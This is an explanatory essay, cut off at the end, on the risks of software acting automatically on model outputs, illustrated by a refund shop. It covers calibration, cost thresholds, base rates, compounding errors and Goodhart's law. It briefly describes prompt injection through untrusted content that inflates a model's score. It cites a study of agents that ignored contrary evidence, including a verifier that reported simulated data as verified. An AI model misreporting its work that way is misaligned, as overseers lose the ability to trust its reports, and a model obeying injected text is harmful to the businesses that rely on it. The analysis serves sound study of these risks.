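# Risks of Treating Model Outputs as Authoritative in Automated Decisions

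## How software comes to act on a model's output

An automated decision is an action that a computer program takes without a person approving each one, such as blocking a card payment or moving an email to the spam folder. For decades, programmers wrote the rules behind such actions by hand or fitted a statistical formula to a few columns of numbers. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, have considerably widened the range of decisions that can be automated. Software can now give a model a customer's letter, a contract or the log of another program's activity, along with a question about it, and act on the answer.

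A *decision pipeline* is a chain of software steps that turns an input into an action, using a model for at least one step. The *consumer* is whatever receives the model's output and acts on it, usually another program but sometimes a second model or a person. If the consumer acts without independent evidence that the output is right, the output is an *authoritative signal*. Whether an output is authoritative in this sense depends on how the pipeline is built, not on how good the model is.

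An online shop might receive refund claims by message. Its system sends the customer's message and the order record to a model, which returns a probability that the claim is valid, say 0.93. The shop's code pays the customer because that number is above a threshold of 0.8. Nothing in this process checks whether the parcel arrived, so the 0.93 is an authoritative signal. If the code also fetched the courier's delivery record and paid only when the record supported the claim, the 0.93 would be one piece of evidence among several. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily change this, because a clerk who clicks "approve" when the screen shows 0.93 is treating the number exactly as the code did.

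Part of the risk is that an automated process can continue after a model produces a wrong output. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, draws on earlier literature to sort the failures of LLM applications into fifteen modes. When a model fabricates something in a chat, a reader can at least see it. Vinay observes that inside a pipeline, downstream tools keep using the fabrication and no error signal appears.

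Programs use model outputs in three ways. They run an output as code or a command, use it to select one action from a list that a developer wrote beforehand, or use it as a score for ranking, filtering or rewarding.

### Outputs that another program runs

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, keeps a list of ten risks for applications built on LLMs. The fifth, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. OWASP reasons that anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output, so a program that passes the output on without checking it gives that person indirect access to whatever the next component can do.

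The harm unchecked output can do depends on the component that receives it. If a program passes the output to a system shell, which executes typed commands, an outsider may run commands on the company's server. If the output goes into a web page, a visitor's browser may run a script hidden in it. OWASP also describes a scenario with no attacker, in which a user of a database chat application asks it to delete every table, the model writes the query, and the database runs it unchecked. OWASP adds that the damage is greater when the developer has given the model more privileges than its users are meant to have.

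The remedy is to treat the model as an untrusted source, like any other user. The program validates the model's output before passing it to any backend function. It encodes text for the place where the text will appear, and it uses parameterized queries, which send the command and the values to the database separately so that a value cannot be run as a command. Web developers have followed these rules for user input for many years, and the entry extends them to model output.

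OWASP distinguishes all this from *overreliance*, its term for a broader dependence on the accuracy and appropriateness of a model's output. In the refund shop, a validator can confirm that 0.93 is a number between 0 and 1 and that the refund does not exceed the price of the goods, but the customer may still be lying. An authoritative signal is overreliance built into a program, and the output handling OWASP prescribes does not prevent it.

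### Outputs that select or score

When a model's output only selects an action, the developer has already written every action that can follow, such as pay, refuse or send to billing, and nothing in the output runs as code. Tool calls by AI agents (systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps) are a borderline case, because the model picks a tool from a list but often writes the arguments as well.

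A score leads to action less directly. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes fetching 100 likely search results with an algorithm that needs little computation, then having a model score each for relevance. Together, those scores determine what a reader sees, though no single score triggers an action. A *model judge* is a language model that grades, compares or ranks other outputs or documents, and its scores may determine which version of a product a company ships. The shop could use its 0.93 at the same time to trigger a payment, sort the clerks' queue and grade a chatbot that helps customers write their claims.

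### Decision models

Since September 2026, companies have sold models for these jobs. A *decision model* returns a probability, a score, or one of a fixed set of options, but no free text. TypeSafe AI, a start-up, released the first of the current wave, Jev, on September 14. Microsoft-Decision-1 followed on October 9, and on October 22 OpenAI ended the public beta of its Decisions API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, with Hamel Husain, 2026) also lists models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare, and *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) adds Google's Gemini Decision 1. Classifiers have returned probabilities for decades, in spam filters for example. The new models mainly add convenience, because a developer can write the question in plain language instead of training a classifier.

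According to the *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation, a request to Jev has two parts. The first is a "state", which for the shop would be the customer's message and the order record, and the second is one or more typed questions about that state. Jev evaluates each question separately against the same state and returns values that code can branch on. Willison (2026) notes in *Release* that OpenAI's product supports the same three types of question. Microsoft's model takes yes/no, multiple-choice and rating questions.

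| What comes back | TypeSafe's name | OpenAI's name | A question the shop might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a statement is true | Noul | Predicate | Is this claim valid? |
| One option from a fixed list | Choice | Choice | Is the complaint about damage, lateness or a wrong item? |
| A position on a described scale | Score | Score | How closely does the message match the order record? |

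Developers turn these values into actions with a *confidence gate*, a rule that executes outputs above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person or another check. The shop's gate pays claims above 0.8 and sends the rest to a clerk. In Jev, Choice and Score answers include a separate confidence figure for this purpose, but a Noul answer is a single number between 0 and 1, so the code has to use that number. Such gates are in commercial use or close to it. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Box, a document-storage company, told OpenAI that it classifies business documents this way and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers. Box's evaluation covered 30 insurance certificates.

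The APIs that Saha tested apply a default threshold of 0.50, which can fit an application badly. Suppose a model that looks for failures gives every real failure a score of 0.40 and everything else 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default would miss every failure. Real scores overlap, so moving the threshold trades *precision*, the share of flagged cases that deserve the flag, against *recall*, the share of deserving cases that get flagged. OpenAI's guide, which Levin quotes, tells developers to set thresholds from labelled examples taken from their own application. For the shop, these would be old claims whose validity somebody established by other means. Levin advises checking that each stored answer is correct and that it answers the same question the model will get. Records of which claims the shop paid, for example, don't establish which claims were valid.

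### Calibration

Much of the case for a gate rests on *calibration*, the property that answers given with probability *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. For the shop's question:

P(claim is valid | model returns *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p* that the model returns.

If a calibrated model returns 0.9 for each of a thousand claims, about 900 of them are valid and 100 are not, and the shop pays all thousand. The shop can predict its loss because the model is calibrated, but it can't tell from the scores which claims are invalid.

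A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If nine claims in ten are valid, a model that returns 0.9 for every claim is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell an honest customer from a dishonest one. Calibration also depends on both the model and the cases it is given, so a figure measured on one company's messages may not hold for another's. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that Jev's answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, so Jev was far from calibrated in that middle range.

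### The makers' case for acting directly

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), makes the fullest argument for letting software use a model's outputs directly. Almeida argues that an ordinary LLM can return any text, so a program has to parse and validate it, and the model may still behave unpredictably. Jev returns only values whose structure the developer has defined in advance, which by Almeida's account makes type errors impossible. Almeida also argues that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate it without indicating which cases fall in the other 5%. A model that attaches a calibrated probability to each answer can, because the surrounding code can decline to act when the probability is too low. Almeida claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, that it "can't hallucinate", and that it responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds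 at $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a short chunk of text), with output free. Almeida pitches it as a way to write "smart if-statements", fuzzy rules for places where hand-written logic is too brittle.

Microsoft's case emphasizes speed more. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), the company's announcement, describes decision models as purpose-built for outputs "that software can immediately act on". Microsoft built its model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an existing model, to score a fixed set of options in a single pass, with what the company describes as a calibrated probability for each. When each decision has to wait for the previous one, a delay of 100 milliseconds per decision adds two seconds over 20 decisions. Microsoft claims that its model had the highest accuracy in its own comparison on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions, and that it is 35 times as fast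 as GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

Microsoft (2026) reports that the successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, averages 78.8% accuracy across 102 benchmarks, and recommends using the confidence signal to set thresholds for acting automatically or asking for review. That accuracy implies an average error rate of about 21%, though the benchmarks may be harder or easier than a company's routine cases. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that independent validation of the first model's accuracy and speed was still limited in mid-October, and advises companies to test calibration on their own labelled data and keep people overseeing consequential decisions.

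The argument about form seems right. Code that expects a number will get one, and a bare number cannot carry a command into a database, so a typed output removes much of the danger described in OWASP's entry. But "can't hallucinate" is true only if hallucinating means producing something outside the permitted answers. Jev can still return 0.93 for a false claim, which is in one respect worse than garbled text, because garbled text would at least have crashed the parser. The argument from confidence holds only if the scores are calibrated on the user's own cases. Even then, someone has to grant the permission to act. Vercel, a web-hosting company, makes this point in a tutorial: "Confidence describes the model's answer; it grants no authority." In the tutorial, readers briefly let any classification above 0.95 skip approval and see a risky change go through.

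### Four sources of failure

*Ordinary error* means that the model simply gets something wrong, and some of these errors are foreseeable. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe's documentation states that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. A shop with a 30-day refund window should therefore check the deadline in ordinary code. More generally, TypeSafe recommends asking narrow questions, each one a judgment that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and combining the answers in code.

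An output can also *mean something other than the consumer assumes*. Vinay describes outputs that are valid in syntax but violate a business rule, and so fail silently. Suppose the shop asks Jev for the reason behind a complaint and gets back "damage" with a confidence of 0.9. That figure is confidence that the customer is alleging damage, but code that pays the claim because of it treats it as confidence that the allegation is true. The word "valid" can cause a similar error, since the model may respond to how plausible a story sounds while the shop means that the claim satisfies its policy. Such errors are hard to spot when the output is only a number. Willison had Jev rate every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on whether it was a "Good city?"; Cupertino came top and East Palo Alto bottom, and the output did not explain what "good" meant. For that reason, Willison hopes nobody will use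 Jev to rank job applicants.

*Manipulation* is a deliberate attempt to make a model produce a particular output. The main technique is *prompt injection*, which places instructions or misleading content in data a model reads, so as to change what it does. (OWASP defines the vulnerability more broadly, to include any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways.) Vinay points out that many pipelines join a user's text to the developer's instructions and send the result to the model as one input. The attack works because the model has no dependable way to tell which words came from someone entitled to give it instructions. The attacker need not be the person using the system, since the text can be placed in a web page or document that the model later reads. Text or data from someone with no authority over the decision is *untrusted content*. In the refund shop, this includes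 the customer's message, which the model has to read in order to answer. Restricting the output to a number prevents an attacker from extracting a secret or issuing a command through it, but a dishonest claimant only needs to move the number from 0.4 to 0.9.

*Pressure on the score* can cause harm even without an attack. Customers whose claims fail may reword them and try again, and those who succeed may tell their friends what they wrote. The shop's own developers may also tune the claim-writing chatbot until its drafts score well. In both cases the score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. By Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people select or optimise for it. Even if everyone is telling the truth as they see it, the claims above 0.8 will come to include more and more that merely resemble valid ones. The shop is then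 applying a threshold it set carefully on last year's claims to messages that differ from them.

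## What theory says about errors that are acted on

The refund shop pays every claim that its model scores above 0.8. Whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold depends on what the shop's two possible mistakes cost. Suppose that paying an invalid claim costs 100, mostly the price of the goods, and that refusing a valid one costs 25 in complaints and lost custom. Correct decisions cost nothing. If a claim has probability *p* of being valid, then:

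expected cost of paying = 100 × (1 − *p*)

expected cost of refusing = 25 × *p*

Paying costs less on average when 100 × (1 − *p*) < 25 × *p*, that is, when *p* > 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. At 0.93, paying costs the shop an average of 7 and refusing costs 23.25. At 0.7, the claim is probably valid, but the shop should still refuse it because refusing costs an average of 17.5 and paying costs 30.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general formula and makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can rationally refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, so the threshold for approval rises with the amount. Elkan assumes that the bank loses $20 by annoying an honest customer, gains $20 by stopping a fraud and earns 2% on a legitimate payment. On those figures, it should approve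 a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be. A threshold of 0.5, the default in the APIs that Saha tested, is right only if the two mistakes cause equal losses.

### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The derivation assumes that *p* is a true frequency. If claims that score 0.9 are valid only 70% of the time, the shop loses an average of 30 on each one it pays, while refusing them would lose an average of 17.5.

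Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, express the link between calibration and decisions through *swap regret*. This is the amount by which someone could have done better, in hindsight, by exchanging one action for another wherever they took it, for example by refusing all the claims they paid. If a rule *r* turns a prediction *p* into an action, and *U* is the value of that action given the outcome *y*, then:

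swap regret = the maximum over σ of E[*U*(σ(*r*(*p*)), *y*) − *U*(*r*(*p*), *y*)]

where σ is any scheme for exchanging actions. Predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who takes them at face value has any swap regret, whatever their costs. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) credits this result to Foster and Vohra. It means that one set of calibrated scores would serve both the refund shop and a competitor for whom a wrong payout costs ten times as much. But the guarantee covers only decisions based on the score alone. The shop might still do much better by looking at the courier's delivery record.

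Calibration is harder to check than its definition suggests. Bairaktari and colleagues show that no measure of calibration error can both limit the regret of someone who takes every probability at face value and be estimated reliably from a finite sample. If every claim gets a slightly different score, one could pick the right action for each score in hindsight, and by that comparison even a perfect predictor looks bad. They avoid this problem by having the decision maker round the scores before acting, so that many claims share a value. With the best of the older measures, the estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many labelled claims. They propose a measure that needs fewer.

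### When to decline to decide

So far the shop could only pay or refuse. It can also *abstain*, which means declining to decide and passing the case to another decision maker, such as a clerk. Chow set out the best rule for when to abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule in a general form, which is to abstain whenever the expected cost of deciding is at least the cost of abstaining.

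If a clerk costs 5 per claim and is always right, the shop should pay when *p* is above 0.95, where 100 × (1 − *p*) < 5, and refuse when *p* is below 0.2, where 25 × *p* < 5. It should send the claims in between to the clerk.

| Probability that the claim is valid | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | Cost of asking a clerk | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 2.50 | 5 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | 50 | 12.50 | 5 | Ask |
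| 0.85 | 15 | 21.25 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 3 | 24.25 | 5 | Pay |

Under its actual gate, the shop pays every claim above 0.8 and sends the rest to a clerk. A threshold of 0.8 is right for choosing between paying and refusing, but too low for choosing between paying and asking a clerk. Paying a claim at 0.85 loses the shop 15 on average, while a clerk would settle it for 5. The shop also wastes clerks' time on weak claims, those below 0.2.

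Clerks make mistakes too, and the cost of asking a clerk should include the expected cost of those mistakes. If they add 4 per claim, the range worth sending to a clerk narrows to claims between 0.36 and 0.91. If the total cost of asking exceeds 20, no claims are worth sending, because the cheaper of paying and refusing never costs more than 20 on average.

All of this requires the shop to know its costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that such costs are usually unknown in practice. The shop can easily look up the price of the goods, but the cost of 25 for wrongly refusing a customer is a guess. If the true figure were 100, the threshold between paying and refusing would drop to 0.5.

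Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, but only where an error would move a case across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Islam found errors large enough to matter in the middle range of confidence of Jev, a commercial product.

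### Rare events

Suppose the shop adds a fraud detector that flags 95% of fraudulent claims (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes 95% of honest ones (its *specificity*). One claim in a hundred is fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, which is 495. By Bayes' theorem:

P(fraud | flag) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

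So a detector that could fairly be advertised as 95% accurate is right about only 16% or so of the claims it flags. If the shop closes every flagged account, it closes five honest accounts for each dishonest one. Catching every fraud would raise the 16% only to 17%. To be right about 80% of the claims it flags, the detector would have to pass about 99.8% of honest claims.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they neglect how rare an event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same calculation to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from real attacks. For two thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless record in 100,000.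 At a hundred false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. Axelsson said these rates were assumptions and left measuring them for future work, so the calculation can't establish how any installed detector performs.

A flag raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 16%, which is still a good reason to look at the delivery record. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for a company that relies on the alarm alone: acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A second detector of the same quality, run on the flagged claims, would raise the probability to about 78% if its errors were independent of the first one's. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two models that read the same message are likely to flag the same honest customers.

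### Chains of steps

Many pipelines have more than one step that can fail. The shop's might extract the order number, find the order, classify the complaint, read the photograph, and so on through ten steps, each taking the previous output as given. If every step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

With an error rate of ε per step, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is (1 − ε)^*N*. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this is never more than *e*^(−ε*N*), so the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. At 98% accuracy per step, it drops below one half after 35 steps. A company that wants ten steps to succeed 99% of the time needs each one to be right 99.9% of the time.

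Real steps are rarely independent. If one blurred photograph causes every mistake in a run, the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs and the rest have none. The share of perfect runs in this ten-step chain can range from 80%, if no two mistakes occur in the same run, to 98%, if all ten steps always fail together. The figure for independent steps is near the bottom of that range. For 50 steps the range is from zero to 98%, so per-step accuracy alone is almost no help in predicting how many runs will be perfect.

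Recovering from errors can greatly increase the share of runs that avoid failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of all runs avoid failure through 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of all runs do. Wang and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

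*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes successfully completing a task by breaking it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. Without correction, even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps would require an error rate below one in 1.4 million steps. Voting is one method of correction. If three models each get a step right 98% of the time and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and ten such steps all succeed nearly 99% of the time. This again assumes that the models make mistakes independently, but models often make the same mistakes.

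Feedback has the opposite effect, since one error can make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because hard tasks cause both the first failure and the later ones. They also cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong earlier outputs into a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell. This is better evidence that the errors themselves do harm.

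It is hard to tell from success rates which of these effects dominates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Success would then fall exponentially with task length, with a fixed half-life. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests the reverse, that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, because agents seldom detect and undo early errors. This explanation seems incomplete, because a lack of recovery alone would produce only an exponential decline. For success to fall faster, later steps must also become more error-prone.

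Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on or whether the harder tasks just fail early. If half of all tasks never fail and the other half have a 50% chance of failing at each step, the failure rate among tasks still running is 25% at the first step, 17% at the second and 10% at the third. The rate falls because hard tasks drop out, even though no individual task gets safer. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. This condition did not hold in Zhao's four experiments with two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the identical opening steps every time.

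The same problem affects attempts to attribute a single system's failures to compounding errors. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that an agent answering questions about code got the right result 25% of the time, over an average of 4.8 steps. The paper says that compounding errors fit the data, but calls the hypothesis "structural rather than experimentally isolated". That caution is justified, because any overall success rate is consistent with some success rate per step. Here the rate per step would be about 75%, but nobody measured it. The agent may equally have failed because it chose the wrong tool at the start.

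### How uncertainty disappears between steps

In the compounding calculation a step is either right or wrong. Often a step's output is a reasonable judgment with some doubt attached, and the doubt gets lost on the way to the next step. Suppose the model that reads the photograph finds damage with probability 0.7. The code stores the most likely label, "damaged", and a second model receives that label with the rest of the claim. Among claims where the goods really are damaged, 95% are valid; among the others, 20% are. The second model returns 0.95, and the shop pays. The correct figure is:

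0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725

This is below 0.8, so the shop should have refused or asked a clerk. Both models' outputs were well calibrated for the inputs they received. The error came from the line of code that treated a probability of 0.7 as a certainty.

In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) survey research on what happens to such signals as they pass between components. For each signal, they record what the uncertainty is about, what decision it serves, where it becomes available, whose uncertainty it is and who acts on it. Any of these can change when the signal passes from one component to another, even if the number stays the same, so they argue that failures are "often semantic before they are numeric".

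They name three ways the meaning gets lost. In *semantic drift*, a quantity changes meaning when a component converts it, as when 0.7 becomes "damaged". In *object drift*, a later component treats uncertainty about one thing as uncertainty about another, as when the shop confuses alleged damage with real damage. In *role mismatch*, a company reuses a number for a purpose more demanding than the number can support. A score that sorts the clerks' queue sensibly may be useless for triggering payments, because sorting requires only that better claims score higher, while a payment threshold requires the score itself to be accurate.

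Passing the 0.7 along would only partly solve the problem. Xia and colleagues observe that single numbers are easy to pass between components but carry little information about their scope, while richer signals, such as probability intervals, are harder for the next component to use. Even with the number, the shop can't simply combine the two models' answers if both models read the same customer's message, because a persuasive story may have influenced both. Xia and colleagues say it is an open problem under what conditions a signal stays calibrated after components combine it with others. Their survey classifies mechanisms but doesn't estimate how often each one causes harm.

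Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the loss happens in practice. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models work on a task together. In 19 runs, an agent explicitly acknowledged evidence against an error and carried on unchanged. In one of these, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by asking for verification, and no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 cases where the model placed the start of the error later than existing human labels did, but they leave a broader human check to future work. Because the sample contains only failures, it also can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore a doubt and succeed anyway.

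### Changed populations and chosen inputs

The second model's 0.95 was calibrated for claims with real damage, but the code applied it to claims labeled as damaged. Calibration depends on the cases as well as the model, so it can also fail when the population of claims changes.

For one simple kind of change, Elkan proves how the probabilities should move. Suppose a model is calibrated on last year's claims, of which 90% were valid, and this year only 60% are. If *b* is the old share of valid claims and *b*′ the new one, a correct probability *p* becomes:

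*p*′ = *b*′ × (*p* − *pb*) / (*b* − *pb* + *b*′*p* − *bb*′)

A score of 0.93 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.69. Although the customer's message and the model are the same, the shop should stop paying such claims automatically. If the shop knows the new share, it can correct every score with this formula. The correction assumes that only the mix has changed, so that this year's invalid claims read like last year's.

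A dishonest customer who rewrites a message to look more convincing breaks that assumption. Suppose 1,000 claims score 0.9 and 900 of them are valid, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that score. Of the 800 claims with short messages, 780 are valid, but of the 200 with long messages, only 120 (60%) are. Someone who discovers that long, detailed stories score 0.9 can send only those, and none of their claims will be valid despite the score. After 126 of these false claims, fewer than 80% of all claims at that score are valid, and paying them costs more than refusing them.

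None of the formulas can predict how many customers will try this or how quickly they will learn from each other. The cost threshold uses averages, so it is the same whether a hundred wrong payouts are spread over a year or happen in one night, although the second might leave the shop unable to pay its suppliers. The shop could detect the fall in accuracy by measuring calibration again on recent claims, but only if it can find out which of the claims it paid were false.

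## What theory says about scores that become targets

Customers who send long stories because long stories score 0.9 are breaking the pattern that made the score useful, which is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. People more often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure fails, which a shop needs to know because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, several of which can operate at once.

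### Selecting on a noisy score

Regressional Goodhart can occur even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the shop rates claims in points above or below the average. The shop sees only a claim's score *u*, which is the sum of its true strength *v* and an error *e*. The error might reflect how well the customer writes. Strength and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

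To find the strength it should expect, choose a fraction *k* so that *v* − *ku* is uncorrelated with *u*:

Cov(*v* − *ku*, *u*) = Var(*v*) − *k* × (Var(*v*) + Var(*e*)) = 0

*k* = Var(*v*) / (Var(*v*) + Var(*e*))

For normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so *v* − *ku* averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore:

E[*v* | *u*] = *u* × Var(*v*) / (Var(*v*) + Var(*e*))

If strength and error have equal variances, the expected strength is *u*/2, so a claim that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points stronger than average. If the error has four times the variance, the expected strength is *u*/5, or 2 points. The same reduction applies when the shop's chatbot writes 100 drafts and the shop keeps the highest-scoring one. With both variances equal to 1, that draft scores about 3.5 on average, but its true quality averages about 1.8.

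Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four forms, because higher scores still mean stronger claims on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' theorem gives the correction. A calibrated probability already includes that correction, at least for claims like those used to measure its calibration.

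*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the case where strength and error are related. If *a* is the variance of strength, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, the fraction becomes (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). Suppose people with weak claims put the most effort into their writing, so that *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5. The expected strength is then −*u*/4, and the shop would do better to pay the claims with the lowest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that strength varies more than the error does. A shop can't check that assumption from the scores alone.

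### Rare, large errors

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 999 claims in 1,000 and 6 points too high for the remaining one, perhaps because the customer happened to use a phrase that the model overrates. True strength still follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The shop receives 10,000 claims and selects those above some minimum score.

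| Minimum score | Claims selected | Their average true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 237 | 2.3 |
| 3 | about 23 | 1.9 |
| 4 | about 10 | 0.2 |

Setting a higher minimum score makes the selection worse. Hardly any claim has a true strength of 4, so the model overrates nearly all the claims that score above that minimum.

This is a crude version of what happens with a *heavy-tailed* error, one whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about raising the minimum score indefinitely. If the error is independent of the value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the average value of the remaining cases falls back to the average of all cases. If the tail of the error is thin enough and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps growing. This is because an extreme total usually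 comes from one extreme part, which is more likely to be the part with the heavier tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a *weak* form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), the goal first improves with selection and then declines. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the measure and the goal have correlation *ρ*:

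smallest safe fraction ≈ √(1/*ρ*² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top half, and at 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is better read as a warning than as a limit, because in another of their examples, where the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm began only at about the top one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far its recommendations shift a user's tastes. Across the candidate algorithms, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one that scored highest on the measure achieved a satisfaction of 986, while the highest satisfaction available was 56,539. The model is deliberately simple, and they don't offer it as evidence about real platforms.

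Heavy tails can also defeat a common training safeguard. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a *reward model*, which predicts what people would prefer, and subtract a penalty when the outputs drift from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, some model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time but very rarely produces an output with an enormous reward. They don't prove that training would find one.

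Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails and found little sign of them. Rewards from one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal over 16,000 texts written by another language model. Its rewards on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. But rewards are only indirect evidence about errors, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice. They point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The refund shop's probability is bounded at 1, but a false claim that scores 0.99 costs the shop just as much.

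### Cases unlike the old ones

In the other three mechanisms, the cases themselves change. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes cases outside the range in which the relationship was observed. In the shop's old claims, those with more specific details might have been more likely to be valid, up to the five or six details that customers usually gave. When the shop tunes its claim-writing chatbot for high scores, the drafts may contain thirty. No old claim has that many, so the old claims can't show whether the pattern still holds. The learned pattern may have been an approximation that worked only for ordinary claims, or the true relationship may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. More labelled examples of ordinary claims would not reveal either problem.

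*Causal* Goodhart comes from the decision maker's own intervention. Suppose valid claims usually include a photograph, so the shop asks every customer to attach one. Customers comply, and a photograph no longer separates valid claims from invalid ones, although nobody has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a company that uses a wind model to place so many windmills that they change the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may assign higher scores to longer answers, and selecting on those scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

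In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own goals act on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. The refund shop likewise pays for convincing messages, so dishonest customers send it long stories.

### Customers who know the rule

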